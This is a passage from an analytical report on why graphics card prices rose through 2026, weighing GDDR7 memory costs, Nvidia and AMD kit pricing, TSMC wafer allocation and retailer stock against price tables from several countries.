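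The rise in memory prices probably affected graphics cards later than it affected PC memory. TweakTown's *AMD and NVIDIA graphics cards will be more expensive in early 2026* cites a report from the trade forum Board Channels that supply agreements had fixed GDDR prices through 2025. Retail DDR5 prices were not fixed, and common 32 GB kits went from around $125 to over $250 before the end of that year, according to TechSpot.

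Forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8% to 31%. On 27 November TrendForce said that in its base case, increases would shrink each quarter and prices might be flat in the second half, according to Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Buyers had become slightly more cautious because of uncertainty over US policy on data centers and over Nvidia's financing of smaller cloud companies. TrendForce expects the first broad fall in conventional DRAM contract prices in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026).

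The memory makers expect a longer shortage, a disagreement reflected in the title of Morales (2026), *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Samsung predicts that supply will stay short through 2028. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through the end of 2029, though Kwon notes that this includes volumes still under negotiation. Both companies benefit if customers believe they must sign long contracts now. Even sold-out memory can get cheaper if the contracts let prices move. But TrendForce has underestimated price rises before. It first forecast an 8–13% rise for the last quarter of 2025, then had to raise that to 18–23% less than a month into the quarter.

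### The memory on a card compared with its die

A 2 GB GDDR7 chip cost about $20 in July 2026, according to VideoCardz's sources, cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* (2026). At that price, the eight chips in a 16 GB card such as the RTX 5080 cost $160, and the 16 chips in the 32 GB RTX 5090 cost $320. The RTX 5080's memory would therefore cost Nvidia or its board partner about as much as the graphics die, which costs $131 to $190 on the assumptions used earlier.

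The price of the same chip in early 2025 has to be estimated. Dividing $20 by Peddie's factor of five gives $4. S&P Global puts Samsung's 2025 revenue from conventional DRAM at $0.36 per bit, which only makes sense as a price per gigabit. A 2 GB chip holds 16 gigabits, so that average implies $5.76. GDDR7 was new and fast, so it presumably cost more than average. The table uses a range of $4 to $10 and compares the rise in memory cost with the effect of a 10% increase in TSMC's 4nm prices, the top of analysts' forecast range for 2026.

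| | RTX 5070 | RTX 5080 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 12 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory cost at $20 per 2 GB | $120 | $160 | $320 |
| Estimated rise since early 2025 | $60–96 | $80–128 | $160–256 |
| Die cost added by a 10% TSMC increase | $8–10 | $12–17 | $26–55 |

Memory therefore added roughly five to eleven times as much as wafers did to the cost of an RTX 5080. The gap is smaller for the RTX 5090 because its die is larger, but memory still added about three times as much as wafers, even under the assumptions least favorable to the memory explanation. A 25% price increase from TSMC, the pessimistic case for 2027, would add at most $48 to an RTX 5080, well below the low estimate for memory.

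The $20 price may be too low for late 2026. According to Kwon, an ordinary 2 GB DDR5 chip averaged $60.33 on 27 November on the spot market, where buyers without contracts pay the going rate. Spot prices usually run above contract prices in a shortage, and only a small part of DRAM is sold on the spot market. But a maker that can get close to $60 for a DDR5 chip has little reason to keep making GDDR7 for $20. If GDDR7 reached $60, the memory on an RTX 5080 would cost $480.

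Applying TrendForce's forecasts to the July price gives a lower estimate. A 2 GB chip would cost $24 to $30 by the end of 2027, and the memory in a 16 GB card would cost $190 to $240. That is $30 to $80 more than in July 2026, which is also more than the likely effect of TSMC's January price increase.

### Chips and memory sold as one kit

Nvidia and AMD have usually bought the memory for their cards and sold it to board partners in a kit with the graphics chip. In July, Nvidia told partners it was raising the price of these kits for both GDDR6 and GDDR7 cards, according to a report by the hardware site BenchLife cited in *NVIDIA Reportedly Increased GDDR6 And GDDR7 Kit Prices For Its RTX GPUs* (Khan, 2026).

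Other reports conflict with BenchLife's. TrendForce cites Tom's Hardware as reporting that when memory became scarce in late 2025, Nvidia began leaving board partners to find their own memory. TechSpot gives the same account. BenchLife's report is more specific, and Nvidia could hardly have raised the price of kits it no longer sold. Nvidia may supply memory to some partners and not others.

The shop price of a graphics card depends partly on who buys its memory. If a board partner buys it and both the partner and the shops keep a 10% margin, an extra $100 of memory adds about $123 to the shop price. If Nvidia buys the memory and first keeps a 50% margin on it, the same $100 adds about $247. However, Nvidia is a huge customer of all three memory makers and may well get a better price than a board partner could.

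AMD's kits include GDDR6 memory and sell at a single price, so the price of a kit rises when AMD's memory contract renews at a higher price. For example, if a $400 kit contains $60 of memory and memory prices double, AMD has to charge $460, or 15% more, to recover the added cost.

With the fixed-price agreements ending, Board Channels expected Radeon prices to rise from January 2026. Wccftech's *NVIDIA & AMD Might Increase GPU Prices In Early 2026* reported that GDDR costs had begun to rise and that Nvidia and AMD were both planning price increases. By July, according to *AMD's Radeon GPUs may be the next victim of the RAM crisis* (Williams, 2026), AMD was reportedly considering another increase, again because of memory costs.

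Nvidia's reported price increases look larger than the rise in its memory costs. Saleem, citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, reports that Nvidia raised prices by 10–15% in January, raised them again for high-end cards in May, and raised them by 20–30% on many more models in July. If the January and July percentages apply to the kit, and the kit for a 16 GB card cost $500 at the start of the year, its price would have risen by $160 to $248, while the cost of the card's memory rose by an estimated $80 to $128. The $500 is a guess, and Nvidia may have been catching up after absorbing earlier cost increases, but the pattern would be the same if Nvidia were protecting its percentage margin.

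### Models that memory held back

The clearest effect on Nvidia's range is the delay of its Super cards. The RTX 5080 Super and 5070 Ti Super would carry 24 GB of memory and the RTX 5070 Super 18 GB, using 3 GB chips instead of the present 2 GB ones. In July at least one board partner reportedly already had a card, but Nvidia had told it to wait because the 3 GB chips cost $60 to $70 each. The eight chips in an RTX 5080 Super would cost $480 to $560, which is $320 to $400 more than the 2 GB chips they would replace. The six in an RTX 5070 Super would add $240 to $300.

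Nvidia also reportedly held back a 9 GB version of the RTX 5050, its cheapest card in the series. Three 3 GB chips would cost $180 to $210, while four 2 GB chips would cost $80 and provide only 1 GB less. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Nvidia has not announced the Super cards, but the price gap makes the delay easy to believe.

The supply of 2 GB chips then became less secure. In September, Micron reportedly stopped making both of its 2 GB GDDR7 chips, only months after increasing production (Murtaza, 2026, *Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7*). *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company was moving to more profitable 3 GB chips for AI GPUs. Samsung and SK Hynix already led the market for 2 GB chips, so production of RTX 50 cards can continue without Micron. But the cards now depend on two suppliers instead of three,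 and both have the same incentive to switch to 3 GB chips.

### What more TSMC fabs would change

Memory prices would equally support the TSMC argument's conclusion that card buyers will get no relief. But the argument's third premise is that graphics cards and AI chips compete for the same TSMC capacity, and other companies make the memory. A 16 GB card would still need eight GDDR7 chips from them even if TSMC finished all its Arizona plants.

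More TSMC capacity could make memory scarcer. A wafer of Rubin dies is enough for at most 32 accelerators, which need about 9,200 GB of HBM at 288 GB each. That is nearly four times the memory on the RTX 5080s that a 4nm wafer could supply. But the July plants are unlikely to make chips before 2030, and by then memory makers may have built more fabs too.

If TrendForce is right about 2028, card buyers could benefit from cheaper memory about two years before those plants produce anything. Weaker AI spending would help sooner, because it would free up memory production lines and 4nm wafers.

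### Were graphics chips short as well?

A card needs both a graphics chip and memory, and whichever is scarcer limits how many cards a board partner can build. TSMC's 5/4nm lines were full in mid-2026, so graphics chips may have been short too. *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics card prices climb* (Chen, 2026) and *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) attributed a rise of up to 30% expected in South Korea in August to higher TSMC wafer costs as well as GDDR7. Wafer costs can explain little of a rise that large, particularly since TSMC's main price increase doesn't start until January 2027, but a shortage of chips could explain more.

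Comparing cards that share a die but carry different amounts of memory is a rough way to test whether dies or memory are scarce. A die shortage should raise the prices of both versions by a similar amount, while a memory shortage should raise the price of the version with more memory further. The prices below are Chinese prices that Mujtaba (2026) converted to dollars in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China*.

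| Card | Lowest price on record | Lowest price, late July 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 8 GB | $373 | $472 | $99 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | $425 | $679 | $254 |
| RX 9060 XT, 8 GB | $258 | $325 | $67 |
| RX 9060 XT, 16 GB | $324 | $412 | $88 |

The extra 8 GB on the Nvidia card cost buyers $52 at the record lows and $207 in July, a strong reason to settle for the smaller version. Memory prices evidently matter, but four GDDR7 chips cost only about $80, so sellers charged much more than the memory cost them. Shops were stockpiling cards at the time, and people who run AI models at home may have been willing to pay for 16 GB. The difference on the AMD card grew by only $21, perhaps because GDDR6 rose less than GDDR7 or because AMD's increases had not yet reached Chinese shops.

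Mujtaba says GDDR costs rose tenfold, which would make memory a much bigger factor in graphics card prices. But Khan's article, cited as the source, does not contain that figure. A tenfold rise to $20 would also mean that a 2 GB chip once cost $2, about a third of what Samsung earned in 2025 from ordinary DRAM of the same capacity.

Memory costs explain the smallest share of the price increase for the RTX 5090, the most expensive card. Its price in China rose by $1,919, from a low of $2,656 to $4,575, while its memory cost rose by at most $256. Even with a 50% margin for Nvidia and 10% each for the partner and the shop, that would add only about $630 to the price, a third of the increase. US export limits may have raised the Chinese price, but the card also has the largest die in the range and is the most useful for AI work, so competition for the chip itself is a more plausible explanation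 for the RTX 5090 than for an RTX 5060 Ti.

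## Card supply and prices from July to December 2026

Across ten countries, the cheapest graphics cards in stock cost 35% more in October 2026 than in July, when TSMC made its announcement, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). The increase is consistent with the argument that the expansion would bring buyers no relief, but the new plants could not have affected prices so soon. Competition for TSMC's wafers explains only part of the rise. It better explains the increase for the RTX 5090 than for ordinary gaming cards, whose prices jumped in August after Nvidia reportedly charged board partners more for chips and memory.

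### Prices in the United States and Germany

For each card, TechSpot finds the cheapest model on local price-comparison sites and checks that a shop has it in stock. Its figures are therefore the least a buyer could pay, and they can jump when one shop sells out. The table's November 2025 prices come from TechSpot (2026), and the rest come from TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026). TechSpot collected the July prices just before the rise began. Each cell gives the American price, then the German one.

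| Card | US launch price | November 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | $429 | $400 / €420 | $500 / €540 | $570 / €530 | $730 / €650 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | $749 | $730 / €750 | $1,000 / €1,000 | $960 / €880 | $1,050 / €1,110 |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | $980 / €1,000 | $1,400 / €1,250 | $1,250 / €1,200 | $1,550 / €1,340 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $2,500 / €2,600 | $3,500 / €3,400 | $3,980 / €4,000 | $4,900 / €4,750 |
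| RX 9070 XT | $599 | $580 / €620 | $700 / €700 | $690 / €650 | $750 / €730 |

German prices include value-added tax and American ones leave out sales tax, so the table is better for comparing changes than levels.

In November 2025, four of the five cards were selling in the United States for slightly less than their launch prices. By July 2026 those four cost 15% to 33% more than at launch, and by August they cost 25% to 70% more. The fifth card, the RTX 5090, was already selling above its launch price in November 2025, and by August 2026 it cost almost two and a half times that price.

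Prices kept rising after August. TechSpot found an average increase of 7% in September, and its 35% figure for the three months implies roughly another 10% in October. *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026), a TechSpot buying guide dated 29 November, gives American prices for the two cheapest RTX 50 cards and the most expensive one.

| Card | Launch price | July 2026 | August 2026 | Late November 2026 | Rise since July |
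|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | $249 | $290 | $300 | $450 | 55% |
| RTX 5060 | $299 | $340 | $450 | $460 | 35% |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $3,980 | $4,900 | $6,500 | 63% |

Nearly all of the RTX 5060's price increase had happened by August. Most of the RTX 5050's came in October, when its American price rose from $310 to $420, though in most other countries it rose only a little that month. By late November the two cards' American prices were $10 apart, compared with $50 at launch. Of these three cards, only the RTX 5090 costs more than twice its launch price, although according to the guide, gamers often pay two or three times the intended price.

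Median prices at Newegg, a large American online shop, give a more uneven picture of the summer. Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) compares the medians Tom's Hardware recorded there in June and August. The median rose 39% for the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti and 36% for the RTX 5070, but only 3% for the RTX 5080 and not at all for the RTX 5070 Ti. The RTX 5080's median was already $1,462 in June, when buyers could still find one elsewhere for around $1,250. Much of that card's 24% rise in TechSpot's survey probably came from the cheapest models selling out.

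### Falling prices in the first half of 2026

Prices had already risen once before TSMC's announcement. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the price of the RTX 5070 Ti rose by an average of 25% across the ten countries, with increases ranging from 16% to nearly 40%, according to TechSpot (2026). Many cards then got cheaper. In Germany the RTX 5070 Ti fell from €1,000 in February to €880 in July, and in the United States the RTX 5080 fell from $1,400 to $1,250.

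Khan (2026), in *German GPU Prices Finally Retreat From RAMpocalypse Peak*, describes the same turn in an index of German listings. The index, set at 100 for September 2025, reached 120 in February and fell to 112 by May. TechSpot found that Australian prices in July were on average slightly below launch prices, converted to Australian dollars with local tax added.

Memory prices kept climbing throughout this period, but TechSpot found that in July graphics cards cost only 16% more than their converted launch prices, or 10% more without the RTX 5090. According to TechSpot, card prices had not risen further because shops were still selling cards they had bought months earlier, and high prices had slowed sales, so the old stock lasted longer.

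Most cards held steady in price or got cheaper between April and July, even though TSMC's 5/4nm lines were full in the second quarter. Full production lines evidently don't raise card prices by themselves if shops have stock and buyers are staying away. The RTX 5090 was the exception, and its price rose 12% on average over the same three months.

### The August increases in South Korea and elsewhere

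The August rise reached shops in stages. In July, retailers told TechSpot that 16 GB GeForce cards already cost them 10% to 15% more than a few weeks earlier, and some board partners warned of later increases of up to 40%. Reports that Nvidia was raising prices for the third time that year appeared at the end of July.

South Korea was one of the first places where buyers noticed the price increases. Importers and distributors there told customers to expect RTX 50 cards to cost 20% to 30% more from August, depending on the model, according to 中华网's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50系列在韩国面临最高30%调价* (2026), a Chinese account of a ZDNet Korea report. Khullar put the RTX 5090 above $5,100.

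Accounts of the causes differ. 中华网 cites only the cost of GDDR7, which it says Nvidia passes directly to board partners in the price of its kits. Chen and Khullar also cite TSMC's wafer costs. But TSMC's main price increase was still months away, and even a 10% increase during 2026 would have amounted to little more than 1% of the price of a $1,250 RTX 5080. South Korean buyers also faced higher prices, even though the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix are based there.

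Korean shop prices then rose by more than the distributors had announced. PlayGround.ru's *В Южной Корее цены на GeForce RTX 50 за несколько дней выросли* reports figures that a user called Harukaze5719 gathered from Danawa, a Korean price-comparison site. RTX 50 cards had gone up by about 30% on average since late July, and some models by almost 50%. The increases took days, and more expensive kits could hardly have become finished cards and reached the shops in that time, so sellers must have raised the prices of cards they already had.

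PC Gamer's *The GPU price hike is here* reported that American retailers were also raising prices on their current stock, and that the cheapest RTX 5070 had gone from $550 to $700 in about a week. Some of this may be profiteering, but a shop that expects to pay 30% more for its next delivery also has an ordinary reason to raise prices at once, because it must replace what it sells.

Card prices rose worldwide, but much more in some countries than in others. Between July and August, prices of the eight GeForce models that TechSpot tracked rose by an average of 34% in India, 24% in the United States and 20% in Germany, but only about 10% in Brazil and the Philippines. A few prices didn't rise. The 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti fell 4% in the Philippines, while the 8 GB RX 9060 XT stayed at $360 in the United States and the RX 9070 stayed at £550 in Britain. In Australia, the RTX 5060 rose 11% but still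 cost less than in February.

### PC Partner's supply warning

On 14 August, PC Partner, which makes graphics cards under the Zotac, Inno3D and Manli brands, filed its *Financial Statements and Related Announcement* (2026) for the six months to June. Notebookcheck reports that the company described shortages of graphics chips, graphics memory, CPUs and other components. The company expected card supply to fall further in the second half of the year. Club386's *Entry-level GPU prices are about to get even worse* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "entry-level VGA cards are expected to face even more severe shortages" (VGA is an old name for graphics cards).

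Reports disagreed about the main cause of the shortages. Schräer (2026), in *Grafikkartenhersteller warnt vor Engpässen & Preiserhöhungen*, and TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026) mainly blame graphics memory. James (2026), in *There's a looming GPU supply crisis*, argues that graphics chips themselves are also running short.

The best support for James comes from a briefing PC Partner held after its results. In a note on the briefing, the investment analyst Ng (2026) attributes the fall in the company's own-brand card sales to tighter allocation of chips by Nvidia. Those sales fell 18.4% in the first half, according to the Chinese games site 3DM. The fall is close to estimates reported in March by the investment website NextInsight that Nvidia would supply at least 20% fewer gaming GPUs in 2026 as production resources moved to AI chips.

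This is the most direct evidence that AI chips took supply from graphics cards, but a shortage of GDDR7 memory could have had the same effect. If Nvidia sells the chip and its memory as a kit, a GDDR7 shortage also reduces the number of kits it can deliver. PC Partner cannot tell whether it is receiving fewer kits for that reason or because Nvidia moved wafers to accelerators.

The severe shortage of entry-level cards is also consistent with a shortage of either memory or wafers. At US prices in August, an RTX 5050 sold for $38 per gigabyte of memory, an RTX 5080 for $97 and an RTX 5090 for $153, so a company short of memory would use it in the expensive cards. A company short of wafers would also favor expensive cards, because the RTX 5090 brought in about $6.50 per square millimeter of die and the RTX 5070 about $3.

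PC Partner's accounts show that its prices rose by more than its component costs. Its gross margin rose from 10.5% in the first half of 2025 (*Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025*, 2025) to 16.5% a year later. Revenue rose 1.5%, from HK$6,355 million to about HK$6,450 million, while gross profit rose by around 59%. If the 18.4% drop in unit sales applied to everything the company sells, its cost per unit rose about 16% and its revenue per unit about 24%.

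The company's margin may have widened because it sold cards containing memory bought before prices went up, or because it shifted toward more expensive models. But weak demand alone can't easily explain a wider margin, since sellers who can't find buyers usually have to cut prices. The wider margin is consistent with an analyst's suggestion, reported in Tom's Hardware's *PC Partner warns of rising GPU prices and budget card shortages*, that card makers were raising prices by more than their memory costs had risen.

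### What shipments add

A shortage and strong demand both raise card prices, but shipment figures help tell them apart. Shipments fall and prices rise when suppliers deliver fewer cards to the same number of willing buyers. Shipments also fall when buyers lose interest, but prices then tend to fall too. If shipments and prices both rise, demand is growing faster than supply.

*Kryzys?* (Wedelek, 2026) reports Jon Peddie Research figures for the second quarter of 2026 that appear to rule out a general shortage at that point. Suppliers shipped about 20 million discrete GPUs (graphics chips separate from the main processor), 12.2% more than in the first quarter. Including graphics built into processors, shipments totalled 75.5 million, up 10.4% from the first quarter and 1.1% from a year earlier.

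Laptops account for much of that growth. Shipments of GPUs for laptops rose 16.8% in the quarter, while those for desktop computers fell 4%. Both figures include built-in graphics, so neither measures graphics cards directly, but card shipments probably did worse than the 12.2% suggests. A company with limited GDDR7 or dies could also have supplied laptop makers first.

Demand for desktop cards seems to have been weak in the second quarter. Shipments slipped, most prices were flat or falling, and shops were slow to sell their stock. Nvidia's finance chief had described consumer demand in similar terms in May. However, PC Partner's 18.4% fall and higher margin fit a shortage better. Weak demand and a shortage could both have occurred if Nvidia was already supplying fewer chips to board partners while shops were still selling cards they had bought earlier.

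Once those cards were gone, the smaller deliveries would have affected buyers. The price rises from August onward are consistent with this, but they could also reflect a rush to buy before the next increase. Third-quarter shipment figures would help distinguish the two explanations, because a rush should raise card shipments and a shortage should lower them.

### Which causes fit the timing

American tariffs can explain very little of the August rise, because GeForce prices went up almost as much in Germany. Exchange rates don't explain it either, because a stronger dollar would have raised card prices abroad but not in the United States, where GeForce prices rose by more than the ten-country average of 19%.

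Exchange rates and tariffs can still affect local prices. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU prices spike in Japan* reported in October that cards there cost up to 41% more than on Amazon's American site, and a weak yen could explain part of the gap. It would not explain why the RTX 5060 Ti's price had risen the most, since the exchange rate is the same for every card. A tariff probably didn't cause the jump in the RTX 5050's American price that month, because a new duty should have raised the RTX 5060's price too. A shortage of the cheapest cards, which PC Partner had predicted, is a more likely cause.

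TSMC's wafer prices don't explain any of the changes in card prices well. Any wafer price increase for 2026 was far too small to cause the $270 rise in the RTX 5070 Ti's US price between November and February, or the $300 rise in the RTX 5080's US price from July to August.

Memory is the explanation that best fits the winter rise in card prices. The price gap between the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of the RTX 5060 Ti had widened in China by July, and it also grew in the United States and Germany.

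| RTX 5060 Ti | November 2025 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 8 GB | $340 | $360 | $500 |
| United States, 16 GB | $400 | $570 | $730 |
| Difference | $60 | $210 | $230 |
| Germany, 8 GB | €340 | €340 | €415 |
| Germany, 16 GB | €420 | €530 | €650 |
| Difference | €80 | €190 | €235 |

Between November and July the price of the 8 GB version barely changed, while the 16 GB version rose by $170 in the United States and €110 in Germany. In August both versions rose sharply, the 8 GB version by $140 in the United States. All the memory in the 8 GB version had cost only about $80 in July, and the cost of GDDR7 can't have risen enough in a month to explain the increase.

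A percentage increase in Nvidia's kit prices explains the August price rises better than an increase based on each card's memory. TechSpot found that most GeForce cards rose by around 20% regardless of memory size, whereas in earlier surveys the 16 GB models had risen much more than the 8 GB ones. Memory costs may still have been Nvidia's reason for the increase, but buyers of 8 GB cards paid more than their share of those costs.

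Local demand also affects card prices. Between July and August, the price gap between the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5070 Ti, which use the same die and have the same amount of memory, grew from $290 to $500 in the United States but shrank from €320 to €230 in Germany. A change in wafer or memory prices could not have widened the gap in one country and narrowed it in the other.

Across the ten countries, GeForce prices rose 19% from July to August and Radeon prices 11%, which suggests that a shortage of TSMC's 4nm wafers was not the main cause of the rise. Such a shortage should have affected both brands about equally. The RX 9070 XT and the RTX 5070 Ti have 4nm dies of similar size and the same amount of memory, but in the United States in August the Radeon cost $151 more than at launch and the GeForce $301 more.

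The comparison isn't perfect because AMD uses the older GDDR6 and its cards are less popular for AI work. By early November, TechSpot was reporting that Radeon prices had begun to catch up, which could mean that AMD's kit price increase came a few months after Nvidia's.

Stockpiling could explain why prices rose so quickly in August, but it doesn't by itself explain why they kept rising in September and October. Mujtaba described Chinese shops stocking up in late July, and Saleem reported that rumors of Nvidia's price increase had emptied store shelves. Buyers who stock up early buy less later, so a rise caused only by stockpiling should have partly reversed.

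Wafer allocation is a more plausible explanation for card supply and prices in those later months than in August. Graphics chips take nearly six months to get from order to shop, so the cards on sale in autumn depended on decisions made in spring. At that time gaming demand was weak, card prices were falling, and AI and workstation customers wanted more than Nvidia could supply, so Nvidia would have had good reason to order fewer GeForce chips. By late November, TechSpot described card supply as increasingly limited.

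The price rises also look too large for memory costs alone to explain. The 10% to 15% increase in memory prices forecast for the fourth quarter would add about $16 to $24 to the cost of an RTX 5080, and $8 to $12 to that of an 8 GB card. But the price of the 8 GB RTX 5060 rose by only $10 between August and late November, so memory costs could account for that card's whole autumn increase.

Higher memory prices account for very little of the RTX 5090's price increase. Its American price rose by $1,600 over the same period, while a 15% increase in memory prices would have added about $48 to its cost. The card also kept getting more expensive in spring, when the prices of most other cards were flat or falling, which suggests that its buyers were different from theirs.

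Many RTX 5090 buyers probably wanted the card for AI. In July, Nvidia's RTX Pro 4500, a workstation card with 32 GB of memory, cost about $3,100, according to TechSpot. TechSpot compares its graphics chip to the one in the RTX 5080, which cost $1,250 at the time. The extra 16 GB of memory was worth only about $160 of the roughly $1,850 difference. Gamers who want an RTX 5090 are competing with customers willing to pay that much more for a similar chip.
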